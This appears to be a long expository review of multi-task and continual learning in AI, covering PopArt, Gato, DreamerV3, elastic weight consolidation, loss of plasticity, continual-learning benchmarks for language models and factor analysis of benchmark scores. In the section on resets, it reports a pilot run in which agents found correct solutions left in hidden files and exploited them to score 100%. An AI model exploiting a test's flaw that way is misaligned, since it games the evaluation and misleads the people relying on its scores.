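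Differences in reward scale can turn a deadlock into a loss for one side. If game B's scoring system makes its loss ten times as large, and the network has only w, joint training settles at about −0.82. Game A's loss rises from 1 to about 3.3, while game B's falls to 0.03 in the original units. In general, a small training step of size η changes the loss on task A by approximately

−η(‖g_A‖² + g_A · g_B)

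where g_A and g_B are the two gradients. If they point in similar directions, task B's data speeds up learning on task A. If they point in opposite directions and g_B is larger, the bracket is negative and task A gets worse.

### Giving every game an equal say

Atari games score on very different scales. DQN dealt with this by clipping every reward to between −1 and +1, which lets the same settings work for many games. But an agent trained on clipped rewards can't tell a large reward from a small one, so it may collect many small prizes and ignore a valuable one. Clipping also doesn't give the games equal influence on joint training, because some give rewards far more often than others.

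Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, rescaled the learning signal for each game separately. Their method, PopArt, keeps a running mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ of the returns in game i, where the return is the total future reward with later rewards counting for less. The size of each training step is then proportional to

(G − μᵢ)/σᵢ − nᵢ(s)

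Here G is the observed return and nᵢ(s) is the network's prediction in rescaled units. In *Crazy Climber* the running mean exceeded 2,500, while in *Bowling* it never passed 15. After rescaling, an unusually good result has a similar effect on the weights in either game. As an agent improves, μᵢ and σᵢ change, so PopArt also adjusts the network's last layer to keep its predictions the same when converted back to ordinary points.

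Adding PopArt to the IMPALA agent raised the median score on the 57 games from 59.7% to 110.7%. When rewards were not clipped, PopArt raised the median from 0.3% to 107.0%. Hessel and colleagues also tested a network that had the extra outputs PopArt adds for each game but did no rescaling. It did slightly worse than the original, so the rescaling was responsible for the improvement. These results are strong evidence that unequal reward scales caused much of the earlier failure.

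The shared network did better than a collection of 57 DQN networks that used the same total number of frames. But DQN was an older algorithm, so the comparison doesn't show that sharing weights is better than training the newer agent separately on each game. The median of 110.7% also doesn't show how well the network did on the half of the games where it scored lowest.

A later approach learned from recorded play, which avoided the difficulty of exploring many games at once. Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, trained one network on 4.1 billion steps of good and poor play by DQN agents in 41 games. The network learns to predict both the eventual score and the next action, and when it plays, it favours actions that go with high but plausible scores.

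The largest version, with 200 million weights, scored 126% of human level, compared with 101% for the recordings. Both figures are interquartile means, which leave out the best and worst quarters of the games, so they don't reflect performance on roughly the ten weakest games. Scores rose steadily as the network grew from 10 million to 200 million weights. Single-game specialists still performed best, and Lee and colleagues evaluated only one training run because each run took so long.

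### The same settings or the same weights

DreamerV3 and Gato are both called general agents, but DreamerV3 learns new weights for each task and keeps only its settings the same, while Gato uses the same weights for every task.

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) reports that DreamerV3 outperforms specialised methods across more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. One of its three networks learns a model of the environment, another estimates how good each predicted outcome is, and the third chooses actions. The last two learn mostly from futures that the first predicts, which reduces the need for practice in the real environment.

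Fixed settings have to cope with the same differences in scale that trouble joint training. DreamerV3 compresses large numbers with the function

symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x| + 1)

which turns 15 into about 2.8 and 2,500 into about 7.8. It also rescales returns before it chooses actions, so that one level of exploration suits both frequent and rare rewards.

The earlier preprint, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), describes results in eight domains, including Atari, simulated robots and *Minecraft*. DreamerV3 learned to collect diamonds in *Minecraft* without human examples, which requires finding a sequence of 12 items. Training took nine days on one graphics chip. DreamerV3 did not beat specialised methods on every test. It only matched the best tuned algorithm on one set of 16 games, and another method scored higher on Atari games when practice was limited to two hours.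 The preprint leaves training a single world model across domains to future work, so DreamerV3 is evidence about how general one algorithm can be, but not about whether its skills could fit in one network.

Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) tested this on a much broader range of tasks in *A Generalist Agent*. They trained Gato, a DeepMind network with 1.2 billion weights, on 604 tasks, including Atari games, 3D navigation, conversation and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. Gato converts words, images, joint movements and button presses into a single sequence of symbols and predicts the next symbol, much as a language model predicts text. By default, it also sees the start of a successful demonstration before it acts in a game or with a robot. The demonstration identifies the task, which the shared IMPALA and PopArt networks had to work out without that help.

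Gato scored more than 50% of the expert's score on over 450 of the 604 tasks, on a scale where random play is zero. That is a low threshold, and the number of tasks that pass drops quickly as it rises. In a set of 45 simulated robot-arm tasks, Gato passed 50% of the expert's score on 44 tasks, 80% on 35 and 90% on only 3. On the hardest level of a test of following instructions, it scored 75%, compared with 77% and 90% for two earlier programs trained only on that level.

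#### What Gato lost by covering so much

Reed and colleagues also trained a network of the same size only on Atari. It reached at least average human level in 44 of 51 games, whereas Gato did so in 23. In the seven games where the Atari-only network fell short, the experts that supplied the training data did too. One network of this size could therefore play 44 games at human level, and adding hundreds of other tasks was associated with a drop of 21.

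Limited capacity is one possible explanation. DeepMind kept Gato small so that it could control a robot in real time, and larger versions of Gato did better for the same amount of training data. But the comparison with the Atari-only network matches only network size. Atari made up about a fifth of Gato's training sequences, so Gato may instead have had too little Atari training. A matched test would train both networks on the same number of Atari examples and also train Gato on its other tasks.

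#### Imitating skills that others learned

Gato learned its games and robot tasks by imitating agents that had mostly trained on one task at a time. Those agents had done the trial and error, through reinforcement learning, before Gato's training began. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* criticises this approach because it works only where expert data exists. If researchers must first train a specialist for every task, a network that imitates those specialists can't replace separate training.

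The criticism limits what Gato shows about learning, but copying specialists still tests how many skills one set of weights can hold. A smaller network from the same study, with 79 million weights, learned from specialists in 50 robot-arm tasks and succeeded 96.6% of the time on average. One set of weights can therefore hold many similar skills and still have a high success rate. PopArt's results also show that a shared network can learn from its own play, so sharing weights doesn't require imitation.

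### Whether earlier tasks help with new ones

To test for transfer to unfamiliar tasks, Reed and colleagues left four tasks out of training and then trained versions of Gato on a limited number of demonstrations of each. They compared versions previously trained on all the other data, only data from the same domain, only text and images, or no data.

- **Balancing a pole and assembling an object with a simulated arm:** training on everything helped most. Training on only text and images didn't help with the pole and made the assembly task harder to learn.
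- **Collecting apples in a 3D world:** training on similar 3D tasks was enough, and other data added nothing visible. Text and images alone did help, perhaps because the scenes look fairly natural.
- **The Atari game *Boxing*:** the network that started from nothing did best.

Lee and colleagues got a more encouraging result on Atari. After training on 41 games, their network learned five new ones from 1% of the usual data and beat a different method trained from scratch. That method also improved when it was first trained on the 41 games, which is cleaner evidence of transfer because it compares the method with itself. The five new games were closely similar to training games in the main genres, such as mazes and shooting games, and all the games use the same controls.

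The clearest benefit for a physical robot appeared on a slight variation of a familiar task. Gato had learned to stack red blocks on blue ones. DeepMind then gave it 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, which took under three hours to record, along with some simulated examples. Gato succeeded 60% of the time, while a network trained from scratch on the new demonstrations succeeded once in 200 attempts. The new task used the same arm and similar movements, so the result is good evidence of transfer between close variants but little evidence of transfer from chat or Atari to robotics.

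### Newer results with larger networks and language models

Joint training has done better since researchers adapted larger networks to it. *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (2025) reports that one network trained on many tasks surpassed strong single-task specialists, and that it matched the best specialist with a fortieth of the weight updates. Making the specialists larger stopped helping at about 64 million weights, while the shared network was still improving beyond 250 million. Varied data seems to have made the extra capacity useful. However, the shared network learned from every task, so it saw more examples than any one specialist.

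Training an existing design on more tasks at once can still fail. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) reports that UniZero, a planning agent, performed much worse when it learned many Atari games together. The study therefore compared its own redesigned network, ScaleZero, with separately trained UniZero agents on 26 games. Even if ScaleZero matched them, that would show only that one network of the new design can equal separate networks of the old design.

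*SEAgent* (2025) trained agents to operate computer software. Training one agent on all the programs from the start gave worse results than training a specialist for each. The researchers then trained a single model to imitate the specialists' successful work, and trained it further on all the programs. This model performed better than both the directly trained generalist and the combined specialists. The order of training may therefore matter as much as whether the weights end up shared. But this model needed the specialists' training as well as its own, so it probably used more computation than either alternative.

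Another option is to train specialists separately and merge their weights into one network, instead of storing them side by side as in the AlphaZero package. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared merging with joint training on AppWorld, a test in which language models carry out tasks in simulated apps. It found no statistically significant difference on the main measure. The comparison was too small to detect a gap of one or two tasks, so the two methods may not be exactly equal. Still, the result suggests that one set of weights can have several skills without being trained on them together.

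The best-matched recent comparison favours using one shared network. *Maco-RL* (2026) trained one language model on a mixture of three kinds of agent work and compared it with three specialist models on Claw-Eval, SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) and Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks).

| | Three specialists | One mixed-task model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of output used in training | 1.821 billion | 1.852 billion |
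| Computing time | 13,091 hours | 12,572 hours |
| Average success on the first attempt | 64.28% | 68.41% |

Both totals include the same tokens and computing time for the initial screening of tasks. Without the screening, the mixed model used about 4% more tokens and 6% less computing time, so the totals remain close. The scoring slightly favoured the specialists, because each was scored using the version that did best on its own test, while the mixed model had to use one version for all three. The mixed model's four-point lead under these conditions is good evidence that the tasks helped each other. However, all three tasks involve similar work with software, which makes them more like the DMLab tasks than the Atari games.

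These language-model experiments compare only the final stage of training, after a model has learned from a broad range of text. To test specialisation from the start of training, researchers would have to train two models of the same size with the same amount of computation, one on general text and the other only on, say, medical text. They would also have to decide whether to give both models the same amount of medical text or the same amount of text overall.

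Comparing finished models can't replace such an experiment. The small model that beat a much larger one at choosing software tools differed from it in size and training as well as in breadth, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of sharing weights, though it can help a company choose a product. Outsiders can't run the matched test on the leading commercial models because they don't have access to the training data.

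## Must a general learner keep what it has learned?

A system can be a general learner without keeping what it learns, but only in the sense that one algorithm can learn many different tasks. If someone resets it before every task, it can master each one but end up knowing only the last. A frozen language model, by contrast, keeps what it learned in training but stores nothing new in its weights afterwards. People keep earlier skills as they learn new ones, which researchers call continual learning. A system meant to match people over weeks of varied work must do the same, but researchers disagree about whether the new learning has to go into the weights.

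### Why a new task overwrites an old one

Take again the single weight w whose ideal value is 1 in game A and −1 in game B. If the network learns the games in order, this happens:

1. Training on game A moves w to 1, where A's loss, (w − 1)², is 0.
2. Game B begins and data from game A stops arriving. The loss is now (w + 1)². Its gradient at w = 1 is 4, so training pushes w down.
3. The new loss doesn't depend on game A, so w keeps falling until it reaches −1. A's loss is then 4.

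Joint training left both losses at 1, so training on game A and then game B is much worse for game A and better for game B. A large network usually has some setting of its weights that suits both games, but training on game B alone doesn't favour that setting over others that suit only B. Catastrophic forgetting can therefore happen even when the network has ample capacity for both skills.

One remedy for forgetting is to store data from old tasks and mix it into later training. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues object in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) that the amount of stored data would grow with the number of tasks. They propose storing information about the weights instead.

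### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) makes a weight harder to change if it mattered for an earlier task. After learning task A, the network learns task B by minimising

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)², summed over all weights i

- L_B is the ordinary loss on task B.
- θ*ᵢ is the value of weight i at the end of training on task A.
- Fᵢ, the Fisher information, estimates how sharply the loss on task A rises when weight i changes.
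- λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one.

The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value like a spring, with a stronger pull on more important weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues derive the penalty from Bayes' rule, under which the probability distribution over the weights after both tasks depends on the data from task B and on the distribution after task A. EWC approximates that earlier distribution with a bell curve centered on the old weights, so it no longer needs A's data.

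Suppose a network has two weights. Task A's loss is (w₁ − 1)², which does not depend on w₂, and task B's loss is (w₁ + w₂)². Training on task A ends with both weights at 1. The table shows the result of then training on task B.

| Penalty | w₁ | w₂ | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Equal: (w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)² | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| EWC | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

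EWC leaves w₂ free to change because w₂ has no effect on task A, and that is enough to solve both tasks. An equal penalty on both weights results in a compromise between the tasks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw a similar pattern with images of handwritten digits, where each new task shuffled the pixels differently. With plain training, the network forgot the old tasks. An equal penalty kept it from learning the new ones, while EWC allowed it to handle both.

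They then tried EWC on Atari. Each experiment used ten games that a DQN could play at human level or above. The agent played them in a random order, returning to each several times. They capped its human-normalised score in each game at 1, which is human level, so the maximum total was 10. With plain training, the total never reached 1. With EWC, the agent learned to play several of the games, but its total was still lower than that of ten separate DQNs.

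This is good evidence that one network can keep several games it learned at different times. But other parts of the agent's design helped, including a separate store of recent play for each game and a few weights reserved for each. The games also came back repeatedly, so the agent could relearn whatever it had lost.

### Measuring what a learner keeps

*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) introduced measures that many later studies use. After the system learns each task, the tester checks it on all T tasks. Let R(i, j) be the system's accuracy on task j just after learning task i, and let b(j) be its accuracy on task j before any training.

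- **Average final accuracy:** the mean of R(T, j) over all tasks.
- **Backward transfer:** the mean of R(T, j) − R(j, j) over every task except the last. A large negative value is catastrophic forgetting.
- **Forward transfer:** the mean of R(j − 1, j) − b(j) over every task except the first. It measures how much earlier tasks help with a task the system hasn't yet trained on.

Here are invented results for two systems that learn tasks A, B and C in order. Accuracy before training is 10% on every task. The continuing learner keeps its weights throughout, and the reset learner starts over with new weights for each task.

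| Just after learning | Continuing learner on A, B, C | Reset learner on A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90%, 20%, 10% | 95%, 10%, 10% |
| B | 85%, 88%, 30% | 10%, 95%, 10% |
| C | 80%, 84%, 86% | 10%, 10%, 95% |

The continuing learner's backward transfer is [(80 − 90) + (84 − 88)]/2 = −7 points, and its forward transfer is [(20 − 10) + (30 − 10)]/2 = 15 points. The next table adds a third system, which stores a separate network for each task, as the AlphaZero package does.

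| | Mean score just after learning each task | Average final accuracy | Backward transfer | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing learner | 88% | 83% | −7 | +15 |
| Reset learner | 95% | 38% | −85 | 0 |
| Three stored networks | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0 |

The reset learner beats the continuing learner on every task when the tester checks only the task just learned, but by the end it retains nothing from tasks A and B. Most reports of a system's scores across many tasks, including the 57 separate results for Agent57, give only this kind of score, measured on the task just learned.

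The separate stored networks do best on every measure except forward transfer, so low forgetting is not enough to show that a system is a unified learner. They do worse when the tester limits their size. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained several systems on 20 tasks, each with handwritten digits rotated by a different angle, and gave each separate network a twentieth as many hidden units as the shared network. After five passes through each task's data, the results were as follows.

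| | Average final accuracy | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| One network, plain training in order | 43% | −40 |
| Separate small networks | 67% | 0 |
| EWC | 61% | −11 |
| Gradient episodic memory | 89% | −2 |
| One network, all tasks shuffled together | 89% | Not applicable |

Gradient episodic memory, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's own method, stores some examples from each old task. If a proposed change to the weights would raise the loss on those examples, the method uses the closest change that wouldn't. Here it matched joint training, which suggests that learning tasks one after another doesn't have to reduce accuracy when the tasks are this similar. EWC forgot much less than plain training but performed worse than the separate networks, so its success depends on the tasks and settings.

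*Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) uses "forward transfer" in a second sense, comparing accuracy just after learning a task with that of an independent model trained only on that task. If the reset learner serves as the independent model, the continuing learner's forward transfer is [(88 − 95) + (86 − 95)]/2 = −8 points by this measure, compared with +15 by the other. Its earlier tasks gave it a head start on B and C, but it scored lower than the reset learner after training on them.

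### Networks that stop learning

A network can also lose its ability to learn anything new, a problem called loss of plasticity. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated it in three settings.

In the first experiment, a network learned to tell two kinds of image apart, such as cats and houses, and then moved on to another pair. The pairs came from 1,000 ImageNet categories, and the tasks did not get harder over time. The network reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task it learned about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers. The decline happened at every step size the researchers tried, although some step sizes delayed it.

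The second experiment began with five image categories and added five at a time until there were 100. Old categories stayed in the training data, so forgetting could not explain a decline. At each stage, the researchers compared the network with one trained from scratch on the same categories. Earlier training helped at first, but after 40 categories it became a disadvantage. By the end, the network that had kept its weights was 5% less accurate than the fresh one.

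In the third, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk while the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. Even with constant friction, its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and by 20 million steps the robot was failing every attempt. Loss of plasticity therefore does not require a changing environment, perhaps because a learning robot's own behaviour keeps changing the data it receives.

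Many units in the failing networks had become almost permanently inactive. Penalising large weights helped, and in the ImageNet test it let the network keep improving for at least 5,000 tasks. Continual backpropagation, which regularly gives new random weights to a tiny fraction of the least-used units, worked best overall.

These results are evidence both for and against resets. In their favour, a fresh network learns well, and continual backpropagation in effect resets a few units at a time, sparing the useful ones. Dohare and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the study on large language models, so it is uncertain how severely those models would lose plasticity.

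### Learning that never stops

Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, define a continual learner as an agent that never settles on one fixed way of behaving. An agent here is the same kind of rule as in Legg and Hutter's formula. The definition adds three ideas:

- A **basis** is a set of agents that the designer treats as fixed behaviours. One example is a network design with every possible setting of its weights.
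- A **learning rule** chooses a member of the basis after each new experience. The basis generates an agent if some learning rule reproduces everything that agent does.
- An agent **reaches** the basis if there is some possible history after which it acts like one member forever.

An agent is a continual learner if the basis generates it and it never reaches the basis. A problem is one of continual reinforcement learning if

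every λ* in Λ* never reaches Λ_B

where Λ_B is the basis and Λ* is the set of agents that perform best on the problem.

In one example, an agent moves around one of ten mazes. At each step, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the maze switches to another of the ten. The agent can see its position but not which maze it is in. Any fixed policy that is ideal for the current maze will be wrong after a switch. As expected, a Q-learning program that kept adjusting at a constant rate earned more reward than one whose adjustments shrank to zero.

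This definition doesn't require an agent to remember anything. The successful Q-learning program overwrites its old estimates after each switch and has to relearn a maze when that maze returns. A program that erased everything it had learned at every switch would also count as a continual learner, because it would never settle on a fixed behavior.

Whether a system counts as a continual learner also depends on the choice of basis. If each setting of a language model's weights is one member of the basis, a frozen model has already settled on a member and isn't a continual learner. If the members are fixed rules for answering the latest message alone, the same model could qualify, because its answers keep changing with its context. Abel and colleagues accept this dependence, but argue that the available hardware and the agent's design are usually enough to choose a sensible basis.

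*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) adopts a broader definition that does require retention. A continual learner must improve with experience while keeping useful earlier abilities. Each experience e updates the weights θ and the stored state s, which includes notes and files:

(θ, s) → U(θ, s, e)

The update U can change either or both, so a frozen model that writes itself better notes is learning.

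### Weights, context or something in between

Dohare and colleagues note that networks are usually trained and then frozen, whereas animals keep learning. They argue that deep-learning systems would be much more powerful if they could keep learning too. To add a lot of new data, developers often discard the old network and train a new one on all the data, which can cost millions of dollars for a language model. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) also favours agents that keep updating their policies after release.

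In the 2023 interview with Patel, Legg compared a model's context to working memory and its weights to the cortex, which absorbs general patterns slowly. People also have episodic memory, which depends on the hippocampus and lets them hear a name once and recall it the next day. Legg said that models had nothing like this and that developers were lengthening the context to compensate. He expected the solution to be a change of architecture, because storing a specific fact quickly and extracting deep patterns over a lifetime are different problems. He saw no fundamental obstacle to such a change.

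A simpler view is that a long context, notes and a way to search them are enough for a system to keep what it has learned. Such memory can make a large difference within one task, as the gap between the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses showed. It also can't cause catastrophic forgetting, because the weights don't change. A wrong note is easier to delete than a wrong lesson spread across billions of weights. Researchers can test whether such memory is enough over many tasks by running the same model with and without its history.

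### Language models on sequences of tasks

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) uses sequences of problems in which earlier problems contain clues to later ones. In one sequence, a model answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing labels, and the labels change halfway through. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on series of three to five machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) removes the resets between tasks in existing tests of office assistance and programming. *Continual Learning Exam* has 120 professional tasks with five levels each, and the model must pass one level to unlock the next.

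The weights stay frozen in all four tests.

| Test | What carries over | Does it help? |
|---|---|---|
| Asawa and colleagues | Full history, summaries, notes or retrieved memories | Yes, but the best system makes only 25.4% of the possible improvement |
| Qin and colleagues | Conversation, files and earlier results | Good solutions come sooner, but final results are mostly no better |
| Froger and colleagues | Conversation and files, plus the state of the apps in office tasks | Average success is about the same for two models and 5.9 points lower for a third |
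| *Continual Learning Exam* | Notes, skills and other state kept by the harness | Unclear; the best system passes 47.7% of levels |

*Continual Learning Exam* reports a 5.3-point gain from giving models feedback and a second attempt, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory.

Asawa and colleagues do isolate it, by comparing each system with a copy that sees every problem afresh:

gain = (score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

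A system that scores 40 out of 100 without its history and 55 with it has a gain of 25%, because it gained 15 of the 60 points still available. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best gain with its full history in context. With notes instead, it gained 18.2%. GPT-5.4 also did worse with notes (7.8%) than with its full history (20.1%), but a retrieval system called Mem0 did about as well as full history (20.2%). Models often stuck to early mistakes even after feedback showed they were wrong. The study supports plain context over several more elaborate kinds of memory, but it didn't test methods that update the weights.

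In Qin and colleagues' test, agents that kept their history led fresh agents by an average of 24 points after a quarter of the time, but by only 1.2 points at the deadline. Most of the benefit was a faster or better first solution. Only Sonnet 4.6 finished substantially higher with its history, by 7.6 points, while the differences for the other four agents ranged from −0.9 to +0.4. Keeping their history therefore saved the agents time but rarely led them to solutions that a fresh agent couldn't find. Most of the comparisons used a single pair of runs, so small differences mean little.

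Froger and colleagues found that keeping history can hurt performance. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well on average with their history as without it, but DeepSeek v4 Pro did worse with it on all three sets of tasks. All three models produced 20% to 60% less text per task with their history, partly because they reused what they had written earlier. In one case, an agent wrote a script that stopped after fetching 130 contacts, and later tasks reused the script along with its limit. Runs that used scripts with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for scripts that checked they had everything. This comparison is observational, and the two kinds of script may have come up in different tasks.

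Expanding the context from 200,000 to 1 million tokens made performance on the programming tasks worse, and all three models fell 4.3 to 15.1 points below their scores with resets. This is strong evidence against the idea that these models only needed a longer context. However, all three predate GPT-6 Astra, and newer models may use long histories better.

Training can also improve how a model uses its history. Froger and colleagues trained a smaller model, Muse Glimmer-30B, on office tasks that followed about 100,000 tokens of earlier work, then froze its weights for the test. On programming tasks, which the training did not include, success without resets rose from 25.6% to 42.0%. Ordinary training on the same office tasks, one at a time, left it at 24.4%. Training on single tasks with the long history already in place raised it to 41.3%, so most of the improvement came from practising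 with that history.

### Updating the weights after release

Fewer studies test learning in the weights of language models over long sequences. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) proposes a method that first transfers knowledge from the context into weights that change more slowly, then trains the model on material it generates itself while limiting damage to old skills. It reports consistent gains in four areas, including continual learning and absorbing new facts. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, which presents the method to a wider audience, describes current models as largely static once deployed. The method addresses the gap Legg described by turning what a model has just read into lasting knowledge.

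A study in a much narrower field provides evidence that retention has practical value. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used five years of maintenance data from Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. New configurations kept arriving while old ones stayed in production, and the machines generated too much data to store it all. Continual learning methods predicted better than ordinary retraining on new data and better than a separate model for each configuration, and they reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to the alternatives. Training a separate model for each configuration avoids forgetting, so the advantage over separate models suggests that experience with some configurations helped with others. The study is good evidence for retention, but only weak evidence for generality because all the tasks are versions of one job.

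### When a reset is the right choice

Resetting a system between tasks is the right choice for measuring how well it does each task from a given starting point. Forty tasks with resets are forty separate trials, whereas one continuous session is closer to a single trial, because a mistake in the third task can affect all the later ones. Froger and colleagues therefore calculated their margins of error from whole sequences, of which the programming test had only 11. Resets also make the order of the tasks irrelevant and let a tester add a task later without rerunning the others.

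Resetting a system before each task suits tests of a learning procedure. To measure how efficiently AlphaZero learns a game from nothing, a tester has to start it from nothing. But the score is then a poor guide to how a system will behave if people leave it running from one task to the next, as they do with many programming assistants.

An accident in Froger and colleagues' work shows that resets can conceal what an agent is able to discover. In a pilot run, which they excluded from the results, a configuration error left the correct solutions in a hidden part of the programming files. Agents that kept their history discovered this during the early tasks and reached 100% success by the third. Agents that started afresh never exploited the error, because each reset erased whatever they had found out, and it would have erased a useful discovery too.

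The best design is to run every task with and without experience of earlier tasks, as Asawa, Qin and Froger and their colleagues did, so that the difference in performance measures the effect of that experience. The sequence of tasks matters too, because a system can reuse little from unrelated tasks. *PATH-Bench* (2026) measures how much an example of one task helps a frozen model with another, for every pair in a pool of 120 tasks, and builds its sequences from the results.

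Running tasks both ways does not reveal forgetting if each task appears only once. The tester also has to repeat the early tasks at the end, as the backward transfer measure requires. *LifeMem* (2026) applies that measure to language-model agents with stored memories. A frozen model's weights don't change, so a drop in the score would mean that later experience had displaced or obscured something useful in its memory.

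## What generality scores say about progress toward general AI

No test can include every task, so a generality score is useful only if success on the tested tasks predicts success on others. Current language models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so researchers can place hundreds of models on a single scale. But benchmark scores are much less reliable for predicting which of two leading models will do better on new tasks, or how well a model will do on open-ended work rather than questions with checkable answers.

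### The common factor in models' scores

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is +1 if models' scores on one test form a rising straight line when plotted against their scores on another, and 0 if the plot shows no linear trend. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and the average correlation between tests is about 0.45 to 0.50.

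Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities that could produce such a pattern. With a single factor, the model is

y = λg + e

Here y is a language model's score on one test, g is its position on the common factor, λ is the test's loading and e is everything else. If all the scores have the same spread, the loading is the correlation between the test and the factor, and its square is the share of the variance in scores that the factor accounts for. Two tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 that share only this factor would have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

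Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, applied this method to early language models and found that they needed three factors, for comprehension, reasoning and predicting the next piece of text. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample and found a strong general factor, along with a smaller one for knowledge and reading. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the general factor's average loading as 0.81, which corresponds to about 66% of the differences in scores. Two later analyses, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), found a single factor sufficient.

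| | Models | Tests | Mean correlation | Share of differences explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | 82% by three factors together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | 65.6% by the general factor |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Not given | 75% by one factor |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | Not given | 90% by one component |

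In people, the general factor explains about 40% to 50% of the variation in test scores. The figures for language models are higher, but the figures can't be ranked directly against each other. The 90% figure comes from only 19 models and five tests, and from principal component analysis, which tends to give higher percentages because it doesn't set aside the variation unique to each test. The same study found a correlation of just 0.04 between a programming test, HumanEval, and a hard knowledge test, MMLU-Pro, which was not among the five. Some of the study's correlations use as few as five models, so neither the 90% nor the 0.04 is very reliable.

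The three-factor result also has weaknesses. Burnell and colleagues tested few models relative to the number of tasks, and their factor model fitted the data poorly, although a second statistical method also gave three factors. They also found that models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting text (−0.50). This finding is still a good reason to doubt a single scale, because it suggests that a change that improves one broad ability may harm another.

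*AI Cartography* (2026) describes a way to separate the general from the specific, called a bifactor model:

y = λ₁g + λ₂s + e

The extra factor s affects only the questions in one benchmark and is uncorrelated with g. The size of λ₂ would show how much a benchmark adds once a model's general ability is known. *AI Cartography* itself expresses doubt that real capabilities separate this neatly.

### Why the factor describes a population

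A common factor describes how models differ from one another, so it can't show how general any one of them is. Suppose a company builds ten copies of the AlphaZero package, each with separate networks for chess, shogi and Go, and gives every copy a different amount of training. The copies with more training would be better at all three games. One factor would explain nearly all the differences in their scores, even though each network can play only one game.

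Factor analysis misses any ability on which all the models score the same, as it does in tests on people. For example, it would miss long-term memory storage if every model scored zero for it, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did.

The strength of the factor depends on which models are in the sample. The 29 models of 2023 had between 0.4 billion and 530 billion weights, and larger models tended to be better at comprehension (a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of size), reasoning (0.51) and text prediction (0.49). Part of the common factor is probably just the difference between small and large models. Ilić and Gignac also found that larger models had higher general scores, with diminishing returns. They leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or mainly achievement, meaning skill the models acquired from their training data.

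Even so, a model's score on one benchmark helps predict its score on others. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, which fell only to 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories. If scores are roughly normally distributed, whichever of two randomly chosen models scores higher on one benchmark will also score higher on another about three times in four. For two models of nearly equal ability, the chance is much closer to one in two.

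### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI treats this agreement between benchmarks as the justification for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks into one general score. A plain average would be unfair, because few models take every benchmark and some benchmarks are much harder than others. The index therefore borrows item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the approach. The expected score of model m on benchmark b follows an S-shaped curve:

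expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

- C is the model's capability, which is its ECI.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale.
- α is the slope, which determines how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability.

A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once. A model gets a higher C for doing well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark gets a higher D if capable models do badly on it. Suppose one model has taken benchmarks 1 and 2, and another has taken 2 and 3. Because both have taken benchmark 2, the method can compare the two models and estimate how hard benchmark 3 is relative to benchmark 1.

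The ECI's units are arbitrary. The scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.1, the expected score is 71% for a model with an ECI of 169 and 80% for a model with an ECI of 174.

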